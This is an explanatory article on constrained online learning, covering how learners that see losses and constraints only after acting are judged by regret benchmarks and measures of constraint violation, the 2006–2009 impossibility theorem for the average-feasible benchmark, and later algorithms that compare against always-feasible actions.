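# Learning under safety constraints that are revealed only after acting

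## Acting first and learning the rule afterwards

Constrained online learning is a branch of machine-learning theory about a decision-maker, the learner, that acts repeatedly and finds out only after each action what loss it incurred and whether it broke a rule. The loss and the rule may both change from round to round without following any pattern. Theorists study what the learner can guarantee in advance: how close its total loss can come to that of a good fixed choice, and how much rule-breaking it must accept. Most results belong to online convex optimization, a framework for repeated decisions that makes no statistical assumptions about what comes next but requires losses and rules to have a simple, bowl-like shape.

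Constraints that are revealed only after acting occur in ordinary engineering. In *Optimal Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, Sinha and Vaze (2024) list cloud computing with shifting demand, advertising markets with budgets, and investment under risk limits. They add that revealing all the constraints at once may not be feasible where communication is limited.

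### One round

The learner knows from the start which actions exist. It plays T rounds, and T is called the horizon. Lekeufack and Jordan (2024), in *An Optimistic Algorithm for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, write round t in three steps:

1. The learner picks an action x_t.
2. The environment reveals a loss function f_t, which gives the cost of every possible action in that round, and a constraint function g_t, which expresses the round's rule.
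3. The learner pays the loss f_t(x_t) and incurs the constraint value g_t(x_t).

An action x obeys the rule of round t when g_t(x) is at most 0, and a positive value is the size of the breach. By the time the learner sees g_t, any breach has already happened. It can choose x_{t+1} differently, but it can't take x_t back. (If a round brings several rules, the largest of their values can serve as the single g_t, because that maximum is at most 0 exactly when the action obeys them all.)

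The theory assumes convexity. A set of actions is convex if it contains the segment between any two of its points, and a function is convex if its graph never rises above the segment joining any two points on it. The usual assumptions also limit the size of the action set and the steepness of the functions, so that a small change in action can't turn a small breach into a very large one.

In this theory, an adversary chooses the losses and rules, which need not follow any probability distribution. A guarantee must hold for the worst sequence the adversary could choose. Real operators are rarely hostile, but Orabona (2019) explains in *Online Learning* that the purpose of assuming an adversary is to rule out strategies that rely on a statistical model of the data, since an adversary can change the pattern as soon as the learner acts on its estimate.

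For example, suppose an agent picks a share x between 0 and 1 of a common resource each round. A larger share is better, so the loss is −x. The operator has a limit for each round but reports it only after the agent has chosen. The constraint function is g_t(x) = x − limit_t. The agent starts at 0.5 and from then on copies the most recent limit.

| Round | Share taken | Limit, reported afterwards | Constraint value |
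|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | +0.2 |

In round 2 the agent takes a share that exceeds the limit by 0.2 but would have been allowed in round 1. It then cuts its share to 0.4 in round 3, when the operator would have allowed 0.7. The agent breaks the limit in two of the four rounds, even though the 2.2 it takes in total equals the sum of the four limits.

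### Three ways of adding up breaches

*Hard violation* is the sum of the positive constraint values. Negative values count as zero, so later caution can't offset a breach. In the table, the hard violation is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4.

*Terminal violation* is the sum of all the values, with their signs, if that sum is positive. The values in the table sum to 0, so the terminal violation is 0.

*Budget violation* is the largest total overspend over any run of consecutive rounds. In the table it is 0.2, from round 2 alone or round 4 alone. (Rounds 2 to 4 together come to only 0.1.)

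*Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (Aggarwal, 2026) uses a sequence on which the three measures differ much more. The constraint values alternate between −1 and +1, starting with −1, for an even number of rounds T. Hard violation is T/2, because every second round breaches the constraint by 1. Terminal violation is 0. Budget violation is 1, because the values in any run of consecutive rounds sum to at most 1. After 1,000 rounds, the three measures are therefore 500, 0 and 1 respectively.

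Terminal violation never exceeds budget violation, which never exceeds hard violation, and the three are equal when no constraint value is negative. Unlike terminal violation, budget violation doesn't let early slack offset later violations. If the constraint value is -1 in each of the first T/2 rounds and +1 in each of the rest, terminal violation is 0 but budget violation is T/2, because the worst run of rounds can begin after the negative values end.

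Aggarwal interprets budget violation using a battery that starts full, drains with every overspend and recharges with every underspend, up to its capacity. The budget violation is the smallest capacity at which the battery never runs short of charge. For the four rounds above, a capacity of 0.2 is just enough, because round 2 empties the battery, round 3 refills it and round 4 empties it again. This measure is sensible for energy or credit but poor where every breach is unacceptable, as Aggarwal also notes.

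Even hard violation doesn't measure the number of breaches or the size of the worst one, since a total of 0.4 might be one breach of 0.4 or forty breaches of 0.01. Someone who cares about either quantity needs a different measure.

Papers in this literature use the same term for different measures of violation. Many, including those by Sinha and Vaze and by Lekeufack and Jordan, use CCV (cumulative constraint violation) for hard violation, while Aggarwal uses it for terminal violation. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (2026) uses the full phrase for the signed total, and notes that this is weaker than hard violation because negative values can cancel positive ones. Two papers that report the same rate for "CCV" can therefore have quite different guarantees.

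### Regret and its benchmark

Performance needs a yardstick too. Total loss won't do by itself, since an adversary can make every action expensive. The standard yardstick is *regret*: the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed action in some benchmark set, chosen with hindsight. In symbols, for a fixed action u,

regret against u = [f_1(x_1) + … + f_T(x_T)] − [f_1(u) + … + f_T(u)],

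and the regret is the largest value of this over all u in the set.

Orabona motivates comparing the learner with one fixed action by starting with a guessing game on random data, where the best strategy is a single fixed guess. He keeps this benchmark after dropping the randomness. It may seem weak, and he grants that it is less clearly the right one for arbitrary sequences.

The usual aim is *sublinear* regret, which grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so the average per round tends to zero or below. For example, regret of √T is 10 after 100 rounds (0.1 per round) and 100 after 10,000 rounds (0.01 per round). Papers write O(√T) for "at most a constant times √T". Violation can also be sublinear, but that doesn't guarantee that breaches stop. If hard violation grows like √T, the average breach per round tends to zero, but the total still grows without limit.

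The agent's regret depends on which fixed actions are in the benchmark set. With no rules, the best fixed share in the example is 1, which gives a total loss of −4, so the agent's regret is −2.2 + 4 = 1.8. But a share of 1 breaks all four limits, so it is hardly a fair comparison. Researchers restrict the set in two ways.

The *average-feasible* benchmark has to satisfy the rules only on average, meaning that the sum of g_t(u) over all rounds must be at most 0. In the example, this allows any share up to the mean limit, 0.55. The *always-feasible* benchmark has to satisfy the rule in every round, so in the example it can't exceed the lowest limit, 0.4. The agent's regret is 0 against the share of 0.55 and −0.6 against the share of 0.4. The second regret is negative partly because the agent broke limits that a share of 0.4 stays within.

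Every always-feasible action is also average-feasible, so the average-feasible benchmark is at least as hard to match. Neely and Yu (2017) say in *Online Convex Optimization with Time-Varying Constraints* that they would prefer this benchmark. However, Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009) had already proved in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* that in general no learner can attain it.

The always-feasible benchmark makes sense only if some action is feasible in every round, an assumption called *common feasibility*. It holds in the resource example because a share of 0 satisfies any upper limit. It would fail if the operator capped the share at 0.4 in one round and required at least 0.6 in another. Common feasibility doesn't guarantee that the learner can find such an action. Neely and Yu's algorithm, for instance, never needs to know the set of always-feasible actions.

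A stronger assumption is that some single action s obeys every rule with room to spare, so that g_t(s) ≤ −η in all rounds for some positive η. The amount η is called the *strict-feasibility margin*, and optimization theorists call the existence of a positive margin Slater's condition. In the four rounds above, a share of 0 has a margin of 0.4. Neely and Yu consider the assumption natural wherever a learner can choose to use no resources. Sinha and Vaze object that it excludes an important class of rules, those whose constraint function is never negative. For example, if the operator reported only the size of an overrun, and zero otherwise, no action would have a positive margin.

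### Why "safe" is not yet a claim

With these definitions it's possible to see how little the word "safe" settles. The table below puts three policies through the same four limits.

| Policy | Hard violation | Terminal violation | Budget violation | Regret, always-feasible | Regret, average-feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the last limit | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Always take 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
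| Always take 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | −2.4 | −1.8 |

Copying the last limit has zero terminal violation, but it breaks half the limits when violations are counted round by round. Taking nothing has zero violation on all three measures, but if later limits resemble these, its regret against the always-feasible benchmark keeps growing by about 0.4 every round. Taking everything has very low regret because it ignores the limits.

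A learner can easily bound its violations if it ignores performance, or its regret if it ignores the rules, so a meaningful guarantee has to bound both and specify the regret benchmark and the violation measure. The benchmark affects safety because it determines how close to the limit the learner must go to keep up. An agent that knows nothing about the limits and takes any of the resource cannot guarantee that it will never breach them, because the limit may be lower than whatever positive share it takes in round 1.

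### Online gradient descent

Many of the algorithms for this problem build on a method that handles losses only, *projected online gradient descent*. The gradient of f_t at x_t, written ∇f_t(x_t), points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. After each round the learner takes a step the opposite way, and if the step leaves the action set, it moves to the nearest point inside:

x_{t+1} = the projection of x_t − η∇f_t(x_t) onto the action set.

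Here η is the step size (no relation to the margin above). Orabona's proof that this works is short. Take any fixed action u. Projection never increases the distance to a point inside the set, and convexity ensures that the loss gap f_t(x_t) − f_t(u) is at most the gradient times (x_t − u). Together these give

2η[f_t(x_t) − f_t(u)] ≤ |x_t − u|² − |x_{t+1} − u|² + η²|∇f_t(x_t)|².

Whenever the learner does much worse than u, its next action is closer to u, apart from a small error term. When these inequalities are summed over all rounds, the distances cancel in pairs, so if the action set has diameter D and no gradient is longer than L, the regret is at most D²/(2η) + ηL²T/2. Choosing η = D/(L√T) balances the two terms and gives regret of at most DL√T. A learner that doesn't know T in advance can shrink its steps over time, and *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) proves a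 bound 1.5 times as large for that version.

In the resource example, D and L are both 1, so the regret after 10,000 rounds is at most 100. But the gradient of −x is −1 in every round, so the agent raises its share by η each time until it reaches 1 and then stays there. This satisfies the regret bound but breaks every limit below 1. Constrained algorithms therefore have to include the rules in the update. Sinha and Vaze run gradient descent on a combined loss that gives breaches more weight as more violation accumulates. *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret* (Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze, 2026) analyses a method that keeps the plain gradient step but then projects onto the actions that satisfy every rule revealed so far.

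### Not knowing this rule, and not knowing the next ones

A learner in this setting acts without knowing the current round's rule or any later rule. These two kinds of ignorance cause different problems, though they are easy to confuse.

If the operator announced each limit just before the agent acted, but said nothing about future limits, the agent could take exactly the limit every time. It would collect 2.2 over the four rounds, matching even the average-feasible benchmark without a breach. More generally, a learner that sees f_t and g_t before acting can pick the action with the lowest loss among those the current rule permits. An always-feasible action is one of those, so it can't do better in any round, and the learner's regret against it is never positive, even though the learner doesn't know the future. The same holds for losses without rules. Orabona traces the squared-gradient terms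 in the bound above to the learner's acting before it sees the loss, and those terms become non-positive if it sees the loss first.

Not knowing future limits can make an agent fall short of the average-feasible benchmark. Suppose the resource is worth 1 per unit in round 1 and nothing in round 2, and the limits are 0.2 and then 0.8. A fixed share of 0.5 meets the limits on average and gains 0.5. An agent that sees each limit before acting and never exceeds it gains only 0.2. To match the fixed share, it would have to exceed the first limit by 0.3 and rely on staying far enough below the second to make up for it. If the second limit then turned out to be 0.2, even taking nothing in that round would leave a terminal violation of 0.1.

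The opposite case is a limit that stays the same in every round, say 0.5, where the learner knows this but not the limit's value. The learner may breach the limit in round 1, but if the operator's report then gives the whole rule and not just a noisy hint of it, the learner knows the limit for all later rounds and need not breach it again.

Sinha and Vaze draw the same distinction between their problem and an older one, nested convex body chasing. In the older problem, the learner, or chaser, sees each new allowed set before moving into it, and each set lies inside the last. The chaser therefore never breaches a constraint, and is judged by the total distance it moves. An act-first learner can imitate this one round late by playing the chaser's position from the previous round. The learner's breach in any round is then at most the steepness of the rule times the distance the chaser moves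 in that round. In the resource example, the learner opens with a guess of 0.5 and then plays the lowest limit reported so far, which gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4. Its only breach is 0.2, in round 2.

Forecasts can also narrow the gap. Lekeufack and Jordan let the learner end each round by predicting the gradients of the next loss and the next constraint. A good prediction gives the learner much of the benefit of seeing the next constraint before acting, but rounds after that remain unknown.

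## The first impossibility theorem, 2006–2009

The proof that no learner can in general match the average-feasible benchmark goes back to *Online Learning with Constraints* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2006). The full argument is in the 2009 paper by Mannor and colleagues, who treat the problem as a repeated game between the learner and an opponent called Nature. In each round, the learner picks a row of a table and Nature picks a column, and neither sees the other's choice first. The entry where the row and column meet gives the learner's reward and penalty. The learner knows the table from the start and finds out the column after acting, so it then knows what reward and penalty every row would have brought.

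The learner's task is to earn a high average reward while keeping its average penalty within a given limit. In one of the paper's examples, a wireless transmitter has to deliver as many messages as possible under a cap on average power, without knowing how much power the next message will need.

Both players may randomise. A *mixed action* assigns a probability to each row (or, for Nature, to each column), and its reward and penalty are the expected values.

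### Reward-in-hindsight

Suppose Nature has so far played the columns with frequencies q. The *reward-in-hindsight*, written r*(q), is the highest average reward that any fixed mixed action would have earned against q while keeping its average penalty within the limit. This is the average-feasible benchmark, stated as a reward per round. It depends on how often Nature played each column, not on the order.

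Mannor and colleagues call a function r(q) *attainable* if the learner has a strategy that meets two conditions whatever Nature does. Any shortfall of its average reward below r(q) must tend to zero, and so must any excess of its average penalty over the limit. Both conditions apply at all late times, not just at one final round. If r* were attainable, a learner could achieve both sublinear regret against the average-feasible benchmark and sublinear terminal violation.

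The one assumption the theory needs is that the learner can answer any mixed action by Nature with a mixed action that keeps the expected penalty within the limit. Without it, Nature could find a mixed action that puts the expected penalty over the limit however the learner responds, and repeat it forever.

### A game with two rows and two columns

Mannor and colleagues prove the impossibility with a very small game. The limit on the average penalty is 0.

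| | Nature plays column 1 | Nature plays column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Learner plays row 1 | reward 1, penalty −1 | reward 1, penalty 1 |
| Learner plays row 2 | reward 0, penalty −1 | reward −1, penalty −1 |

Row 1 always earns 1 but breaks the limit whenever Nature plays column 2. Row 2 earns nothing or loses 1, but its penalty is −1 in both columns, so it is always feasible, with a strict-feasibility margin of 1. The learner knows this before the game begins, so the game's difficulty does not come from the lack of a safe option.

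Let q be the frequency of column 2 and α the probability with which a fixed mixed action plays row 1. The penalty is −1 except when row 1 meets column 2, which happens in a fraction αq of the rounds and raises the penalty by 2. So

average reward = α − (1 − α)q,

average penalty = 2αq − 1.

Both grow with α, so the best choice in hindsight is the largest α that keeps 2αq − 1 at or below 0. If q is at most 1/2, that is α = 1, and the reward is 1. If q is larger, it is α = 1/(2q), and substituting this into the reward gives

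r*(q) = 1/2 + 1/(2q) − q.

At q = 1 this is 0, because a learner that faces only column 2 must split its rounds evenly between the two rows, and the rewards cancel.

If Nature plays column 2 for 100 rounds and then column 1 for 100 rounds, q is 1/2 over the whole game, so r* is 1. The player achieves r* by playing row 1 in every round, which gives a total reward of 200 and a penalty of +100 in the first half and −100 in the second.

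A learner that keeps to the limit as it goes does much worse. It plays row 1 in only 50 of the first 100 rounds, for a reward of 0 and a penalty of 0, and then earns 100 in the second half, so its average reward is 1/2. It finishes with a total penalty of −100. That slack would have let it switch 50 rounds in the first half from row 2 to row 1, gaining 2 each time and recovering the 100 it lost.

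The learner could instead play row 1 from the start and trust that column 1 will come. If it doesn't, the learner is 100 over the limit after 100 rounds, and the excess keeps growing.

### Nature's strategy

Nature can exploit this dilemma indefinitely by repeating two steps.

1. Nature plays column 2 until the learner's overall frequency of row 1, counted from the beginning of the game, is 3/4 or less.
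2. Nature then plays column 1 for as many rounds as the first step lasted, and goes back to step 1.

A learner that respects the limit cannot keep Nature in step 1 forever. To do so, it would have to keep playing row 1 more than three quarters of the time while Nature played only column 2. The average penalty would then settle at 2 × 3/4 − 1 = 1/2 or more, far over the limit. To respect the limit, the learner must lower its frequency of row 1 towards 1/2, which triggers step 2 when the frequency passes 3/4. So Nature completes infinitely many cycles.

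Suppose a cycle ends at round t and its first step ended at round s. The two steps of each cycle are equally long, so by round t Nature has played each column half the time, and r* is 1. The second step lasted at most s rounds, so s is at least t/2. By round s the learner had played row 2 in at least a quarter of the rounds, which is at least t/8 rounds. Row 2 earns at most 0 and row 1 at most 1, so the learner's average reward at round t is at most 7/8.

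This happens at the end of every cycle, so the regret is at least t/8 infinitely often and r* isn't attainable. The 7/8 overstates the learner's average reward, because it ignores the rounds in which row 2 loses 1. In a first cycle of 100 plus 100 rounds, a learner that brings its frequency down to exactly 3/4 earns 75 − 25 + 100 = 150, an average of 3/4. It is also 50 over the limit at the halfway point.

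The same manoeuvre works against other hindsight targets. In *Approachability in Unknown Games*, Mannor, Perchet and Stoltz (2014) apply it to a learner with two actions that aims to bring its average payoff as close to zero as some fixed mix of them would have. The opponent keeps to one course long enough to commit the learner to a way of playing, then changes so sharply that the learner can't catch up in the same number of rounds again. They trace the difficulty to the fact that the best result in hindsight can change faster than the learner's average.

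### What the learner can attain

Mannor and colleagues obtain their positive result by replacing r* with its *closed convex hull*, the highest continuous convex function that never exceeds r*. In the two-by-two game, this is the line 1 − q, which runs from 1 at q = 0 to 0 at q = 1.

| Frequency of column 2 | Reward-in-hindsight r* | Convex hull, attainable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
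| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The gap is widest at q = 1/2, where the learner can guarantee only half of the best reward in hindsight. The hull never falls below the lowest value of r*, which is the highest fixed reward a learner could guarantee regardless of q. In this game that value is 0, so a learner that attains the hull does strictly better than its worst-case guarantee whenever Nature plays column 1 a positive share of the time.

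The proof uses Blackwell's 1956 approachability theorem, which concerns repeated games with vector payoffs. A set of vectors is *approachable* if the learner can make its average payoff converge to the set no matter what the opponent does. The theorem, as stated in *Efficient Opportunistic Approachability* (Marinov, Mohri and colleagues, 2026), is that a convex set is approachable exactly when the learner has, for every action of the opponent, a response that puts the payoff inside the set. This condition is surprisingly weak because it lets the learner choose its response knowing the opponent's action, whereas in the game it has to move without knowing it.

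Blackwell's strategy closes that gap geometrically. If the average payoff so far lies outside the set, the learner finds the nearest point of the set and draws the plane through that point perpendicular to the line joining the two. It then picks a mixed action whose expected payoff lies on the same side of the plane as the set, whatever the opponent does. This pulls the average back towards the set.

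To apply this to the game with penalties, Mannor and colleagues give each round a payoff vector with three parts: the reward, the penalty and a record of which column Nature chose. The average vector contains the learner's average reward and penalty and the column frequencies q. The target set contains every triple in which the penalty is within the limit and the reward is at least the hull's value at q. This set is convex because the hull is a convex function. For every q, the learner also has the required response, because some mixed action earns r*(q) within the limit and r*(q) is never below the hull. The set is therefore approachable, so the hull is attainable.

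The proof fails for r* itself because the set is no longer convex, although the responses still exist. In the two-by-two game, the set contains the triples (reward 1, penalty −1, q = 0) and (reward 0, penalty 0, q = 1). Their midpoint, (1/2, −1/2, 1/2), is outside the set because r* at 1/2 is 1. The cautious learner was at exactly this midpoint after its 200 rounds.

This problem does not arise in ordinary regret minimisation, which has no limit on penalties. Bernstein and Shimkin (2013), in *Response-Based Approachability and its Application to Generalized No-Regret Algorithms*, go through Blackwell's derivation of ordinary regret minimisation, where the best fixed action's reward is convex in q because it is a maximum of functions linear in q. A limit on penalties breaks this convexity because the allowed mixed actions then change with q.

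### Playing against a forecast

Blackwell's theorem shows that a strategy exists, but the strategy requires finding the nearest point of the target set, which may be hard. Mannor and colleagues therefore give a second proof with a more concrete strategy. Before each round, the learner forecasts the probabilities of Nature's columns, then plays the mixed action that would be best within the limit if the forecast were right.

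The forecasts have to be *calibrated*. Across all the rounds in which the forecast for column 2 was close to 70%, Nature must have played column 2 about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other value the forecaster uses regularly. Randomised methods can achieve this against any opponent. Calibration doesn't require the forecaster to predict individual rounds well.

We can see why it is enough by sorting the rounds into groups with nearly equal forecasts. In a group with forecasts near q_i, Nature's actual frequencies are also near q_i, and the learner has played its best permitted response to q_i. The group's average penalty is therefore approximately within the limit, and its average reward is about r*(q_i). The penalty over the whole game is an average of permitted values, so it is also permitted. The reward over the whole game is a weighted average of the values r*(q_i), and the same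 weights average the q_i to the overall frequency q. Such an average cannot be lower than the convex hull of r* at q.

The hull is therefore a lower bound, and the learner's actual average reward depends on the order in which Nature plays the columns, even when column 2 is equally frequent. If Nature tosses a fair coin every round, calibrated forecasts settle near 1/2, the learner plays row 1 nearly always, and its average reward approaches 1. If Nature plays long blocks of each column, the forecasts move between 1 and 0 and the average reward approaches 1/2.

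The drawback is cost. Mannor and colleagues knew of no computationally efficient way of making calibrated forecasts. The number of rounds needed is also a problem when Nature has many columns: Marinov and colleagues report that recent work has ruled out any method whose requirement grows only polynomially in both the number of dimensions and the precision. (With two columns there is only one dimension, so this does no harm in the example.)

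Bernstein and Shimkin's algorithm, which uses neither the projection nor the forecasts, keeps an imaginary record of payoffs alongside the real one. In each round it computes an imaginary mixed action for Nature and the learner's best permitted response to it, and adds the resulting payoff to the imaginary record. The average of this record always lies in the target set. The algorithm chooses its real action to pull the real average towards the imaginary one. After n rounds, the distance between the two averages is at most a constant divided by √n. In 2009 Mannor and colleagues could cite only the slower rate of n^(−1/3) and left open whether the faster one was possible.

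A forecaster can also aim for less than full calibration. *Online Omniprediction with Long-Term Constraints* (Bechavod, Lu and Roth, 2025) only requires forecasts to be right on average over the rounds in which the agent makes each decision. These forecasts keep the agent's regret low against the always-feasible benchmark. Separately, the agent drops any action it has seen break a constraint, so it breaks constraints at most once per action. *Dynamic Regret Bounds for Online Omniprediction with Long Term Constraints* (2025) also uses the forecasts to limit violations when the constraint functions are linear in the outcome. The agent only takes actions that it predicts will satisfy the constraints. If the predictions are unbiased over the rounds in which it takes each action, the actual total of the constraint values can't be much larger than the predicted total, which is at most zero.

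Mannor and colleagues tested two heuristics that need less computation on a power management problem. A controller decides, in each 16-millisecond interval, when to put a computer's processor to sleep. The reward is the time spent asleep, and the penalty is 1 if the user's activity wakes the processor, causing a delay. They used a 90-minute trace of simulated office work with more than 500,000 interrupts. One heuristic forecast the next interrupt from a weighted average of past ones and played the best permitted response. The other weighted its actions by past reward minus a multiple of past penalty, doubling the multiple when the average penalty was over the limit and halving it otherwise. The forecasting heuristic earned more reward at the same average penalty, although its forecasts weren't guaranteed to be calibrated. But the experiment gives little idea of how either method would perform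 against an opponent like the one in the proof, because a recorded trace doesn't react to the controller.

### Why the hull is the best possible with one limit

With a single penalty and a single upper limit, a continuous function is unattainable if it rises above the hull at any point. The proof depends on the order in which Nature plays.

How much reward the learner gains from a slightly higher limit on its average penalty depends on the frequency q. Against column 2 alone, each extra unit of allowed penalty adds one unit of reward, while against column 1 alone it adds none, because row 1 is already within the limit. To limit the learner's reward to the hull at a given frequency, Nature splits that frequency into the pieces whose values of r* average to the hull, and plays each piece as one long block. It orders the blocks from the one where extra penalty adds the most reward to the one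 where it adds the least.

Under this order the learner would gain by exceeding the limit early and making up for it later, but it must be within the limit at each switch from one block to the next. It can save allowance early and use it later, but that trades more valuable allowance for less valuable allowance. So it can do no better than to meet the limit exactly in every block, which yields the hull. In the 200-round example, column 2 has to come first because, with the blocks reversed, the learner can build up 100 of slack against column 1, use it all against column 2, and earn 1 in every round without ever exceeding the limit.

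With several penalties, the block where an extra unit of allowance is worth most may differ from one allowance to another, so there may be no single order that works. Mannor and colleagues left open whether the hull is still the best possible in that case.

### Exceptions

The hindsight reward is attainable whenever r* is convex and continuous, because r* then equals its own convex hull. Mannor and colleagues identify two kinds of game in which this always holds.

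In the first case, the penalty depends only on the learner's action. The set of permitted mixed actions is then the same for every q, each of them earns a reward that is linear in q, and r* is the maximum of these linear functions. For example, suppose the learner earns 1 for matching Nature's choice (row 1 with column 1, or row 2 with column 2) and 0 otherwise. Row 1 always carries a penalty of 1, and row 2 a penalty of 0. With a limit of 1/2, the learner may play row 1 at most half the time, whatever Nature does. If q is the frequency of column 2, r*(q) is the larger of q and 1/2, which is convex. The learner in this game knows the rule completely and is uncertain only about rewards.

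In the other kind, the penalty depends only on Nature's action, so the learner can't influence it. Because the learner is assumed always to have a permitted response, every response must then be permitted, and the problem reduces to ordinary regret minimisation.

Some games in which both players affect the penalty are also harmless, depending on the limit. If the limit in the two-by-two game were 1 instead of 0, the learner could play row 1 forever. If it were −1, the learner could play row 1 until Nature first played column 2, and row 2 from then on. A single bad round doesn't affect a long-run average, and after that round row 2 would also be the best choice in hindsight. The problem arises between these extremes, where row 1 meets the limit against some column frequencies but not others.

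A learner can also do better than the hull if Nature restricts its play. Marinov and colleagues study strategies that exploit this without being told the restriction. Suppose Nature's mixed action never puts more than half its weight on column 2, and the learner sees this mixed action after each round. The relevant hull then covers only frequencies from 0 to 1/2, where r* is always 1, so the learner's average reward approaches 1. With so few columns, the gap shrinks at a rate of 1/√T under their algorithm.

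Outside these exceptions, the goal has to change. Most later work compares the learner with an action that obeys the rule in every round, or over stretches shorter than the whole game. *Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) takes the second approach. Some researchers aim only for a fixed share of the hindsight reward.

### Seeing the rule before acting

The learner in these proofs sees Nature's column only after it moves, but the impossibility does not depend on this delay. Anderson, Iosifidis and Leith (2022) prove in *Lazy Lagrangians with Predictions for Online Learning* that no algorithm can have both sublinear regret against the average-feasible benchmark and sublinear terminal violation, even if it sees f_t and g_t before it chooses x_t.

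They use the same two-by-two game, rewritten for online convex optimization. The action x, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on row 1. Column 1 becomes the loss −x with the constraint function −1, and column 2 becomes the loss −2x with the constraint function 2x − 1. Nature's strategy is also the same. They add the observation that Nature's next column depends only on the learner's past actions, so Nature could announce each column before the learner moves and the argument would hold without changes.

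At the end of a cycle, the best action that is feasible on average is x = 1, and the learner's regret in each round is at least 1 − x_t. The cycle's first step ended at least halfway through the game so far, with the learner's average x below 3/4, so its total regret at round t is at least t/8. If some first step never ends, the average x stays at 3/4 or above while column 2 repeats, and the violation after T rounds is at least T/2 minus a constant.

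Seeing each rule in advance does, by contrast, remove all regret against the always-feasible benchmark. The average-feasible benchmark can break a rule and make up for it later, as row 1 does in the 200-round example, but a learner that knows only the current rule can't tell whether it will get the same chance. So the obstacle seems to be that the learner doesn't know future rules and is compared with a benchmark that can break some of them.

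The proofs mostly support this, but the difficulty doesn't always depend on the learner's ignorance of what Nature will do. Mannor and colleagues show that the learner can't beat the hull even if it knows Nature's whole sequence of blocks in advance. To match row 1 after 200 rounds, it would have to be 100 over the limit after 100 rounds, just as row 1 is. The definition of attainability doesn't allow this when Nature repeats the pattern with ever longer blocks, because the learner has to be close to the limit at all late times. So part of the difficulty in this version of the problem is that the learner's penalties are checked continually, while the benchmark's are checked only at the moment of comparison.

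One can remove this asymmetry by fixing the number of rounds T, telling the learner what it is, and checking the total penalty only at the end. A learner that knew the whole sequence could then copy the benchmark. In the two-by-two game, seeing each column just before acting is enough. The learner's total penalty is twice the number of rounds in which row 1 meets column 2, minus T, so it stays at or below zero if there are at most T/2 such rounds. If the learner plays row 1 against every column 1 and against the first T/2 appearances of column 2, and row 2 against column 2 after that, its regret is never positive.

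Late disclosure matters in this version. Suppose the learner must move first, and Nature plays column 2 for the first half of the game. To guard against a second half that is all column 1, the learner must play row 1 almost throughout the first half, which uses up its allowance. If Nature instead tosses a fair coin in each remaining round, the learner must play row 2 without knowing which column is coming. Its average reward is then about 1/4, compared with 5/12 in hindsight.

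But advance notice lets the agent reach the benchmark only in the two-by-two game. In a 1,000-round version of the earlier two-round example of the shared resource, the agent knows the number of rounds and sees each round's value and limit before it acts. For the first 500 rounds, the resource is worth 1 per unit and the limit is 0.2. After that, the resource is worth nothing, and the limit either rises to 0.8 or stays at 0.2 for the remaining rounds. If it rises, the fixed share of 0.5 gains 250, so the agent must have taken about 0.5 per round in the first half to match it. If the limit stays at 0.2, an agent that did so is 150 over the limit at halfway and can recover at most 100 by taking nothing in the second half. The best compromise is to take 0.45 per round in the first half, which leaves the agent 25 short of the benchmark in the first case and 25 over the limit in the second. Both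 figures grow in proportion to the number of rounds. An agent that doesn't know the later rules therefore cannot attain the benchmark, even if it sees each current rule before acting and knows when its total will be checked.

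## Comparing with an action that breaks no rule, 2012–2024

After 2009, most theorists who studied adversarial rules stopped using the average-feasible benchmark and compared the learner with an action that breaks no rule. Against that benchmark, a learner can have both sublinear regret and sublinear violation, even though it sees each rule only after acting. The first algorithms came from an easier problem, in which the learner knows the rule and breaks it to save computing time.

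### Breaking a known rule to save time

Projected gradient descent moves the action back into the permitted set after every step. If the set is a ball, one formula gives the projection, but for a complicated set each projection is a separate optimisation problem. For instance, if the action is a matrix that must not have negative eigenvalues, the learner has to compute a full eigendecomposition every round.

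In *Trading Regret for Efficiency* (2011, journal version 2012), Mahdavi, Jin and Yang let the learner project onto a surrounding ball instead. They require only that the constraint values, summed over the whole run, stay small, a requirement called a *long-term constraint*. Their rule never changes, so an action that obeys it on average obeys it in every round. The two benchmarks therefore coincide, and the 2009 theorem does not apply.

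Mahdavi and colleagues prove that if a learner runs gradient descent on the loss plus a fixed multiple δ of the breach, then for any δ there are losses and a rule for which either regret or violation grows in proportion to T. For example, let the loss be −x and the rule s(x − 0.5) ≤ 0, with a slope s smaller than 1/δ. Above 0.5, each extra unit of x lowers the loss by 1 and raises the penalty by only δs, which is less than 1. The learner therefore moves to x = 1 and stays there, adding s/2 to the violation every round. A larger δ would fix this case, but the same problem would return under a rule with a small enough slope.

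The solution is to adjust the weight on the rule based on the learner's record, raising it when the learner breaks the rule and lowering it when the learner satisfies the rule with slack. This gives regret of order √T and terminal violation of order T^(3/4). A modified version reduces terminal violation to zero but increases regret to order T^(3/4).

In *Online convex optimization for cumulative constraints*, Yuan and Lamperski (2018) make the guarantee stricter by setting negative constraint values to zero. They bound the sum of the squared breaches by order √T, which implies hard violation of at most order T^(3/4). They also show that, for a single smooth rule and a long enough run, if the first breach is at most order T^(−1/6), every later breach is too.

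### Rules that change and arrive late

These methods update the action using only the rule's value and gradient at the last action, so they don't need to know the rule beforehand. Sun, Dey and Kapoor (2016), in *Risk-Aware Algorithms for Adversarial Contextual Bandits*, noticed that the same kind of algorithm works when the rule changes every round. In one of their examples, a robot moves through an unfamiliar place, and its risk of collision depends on where it has already gone. They assume common feasibility, measure regret against the always-feasible benchmark, and again get √T regret and T^(3/4) terminal violation.

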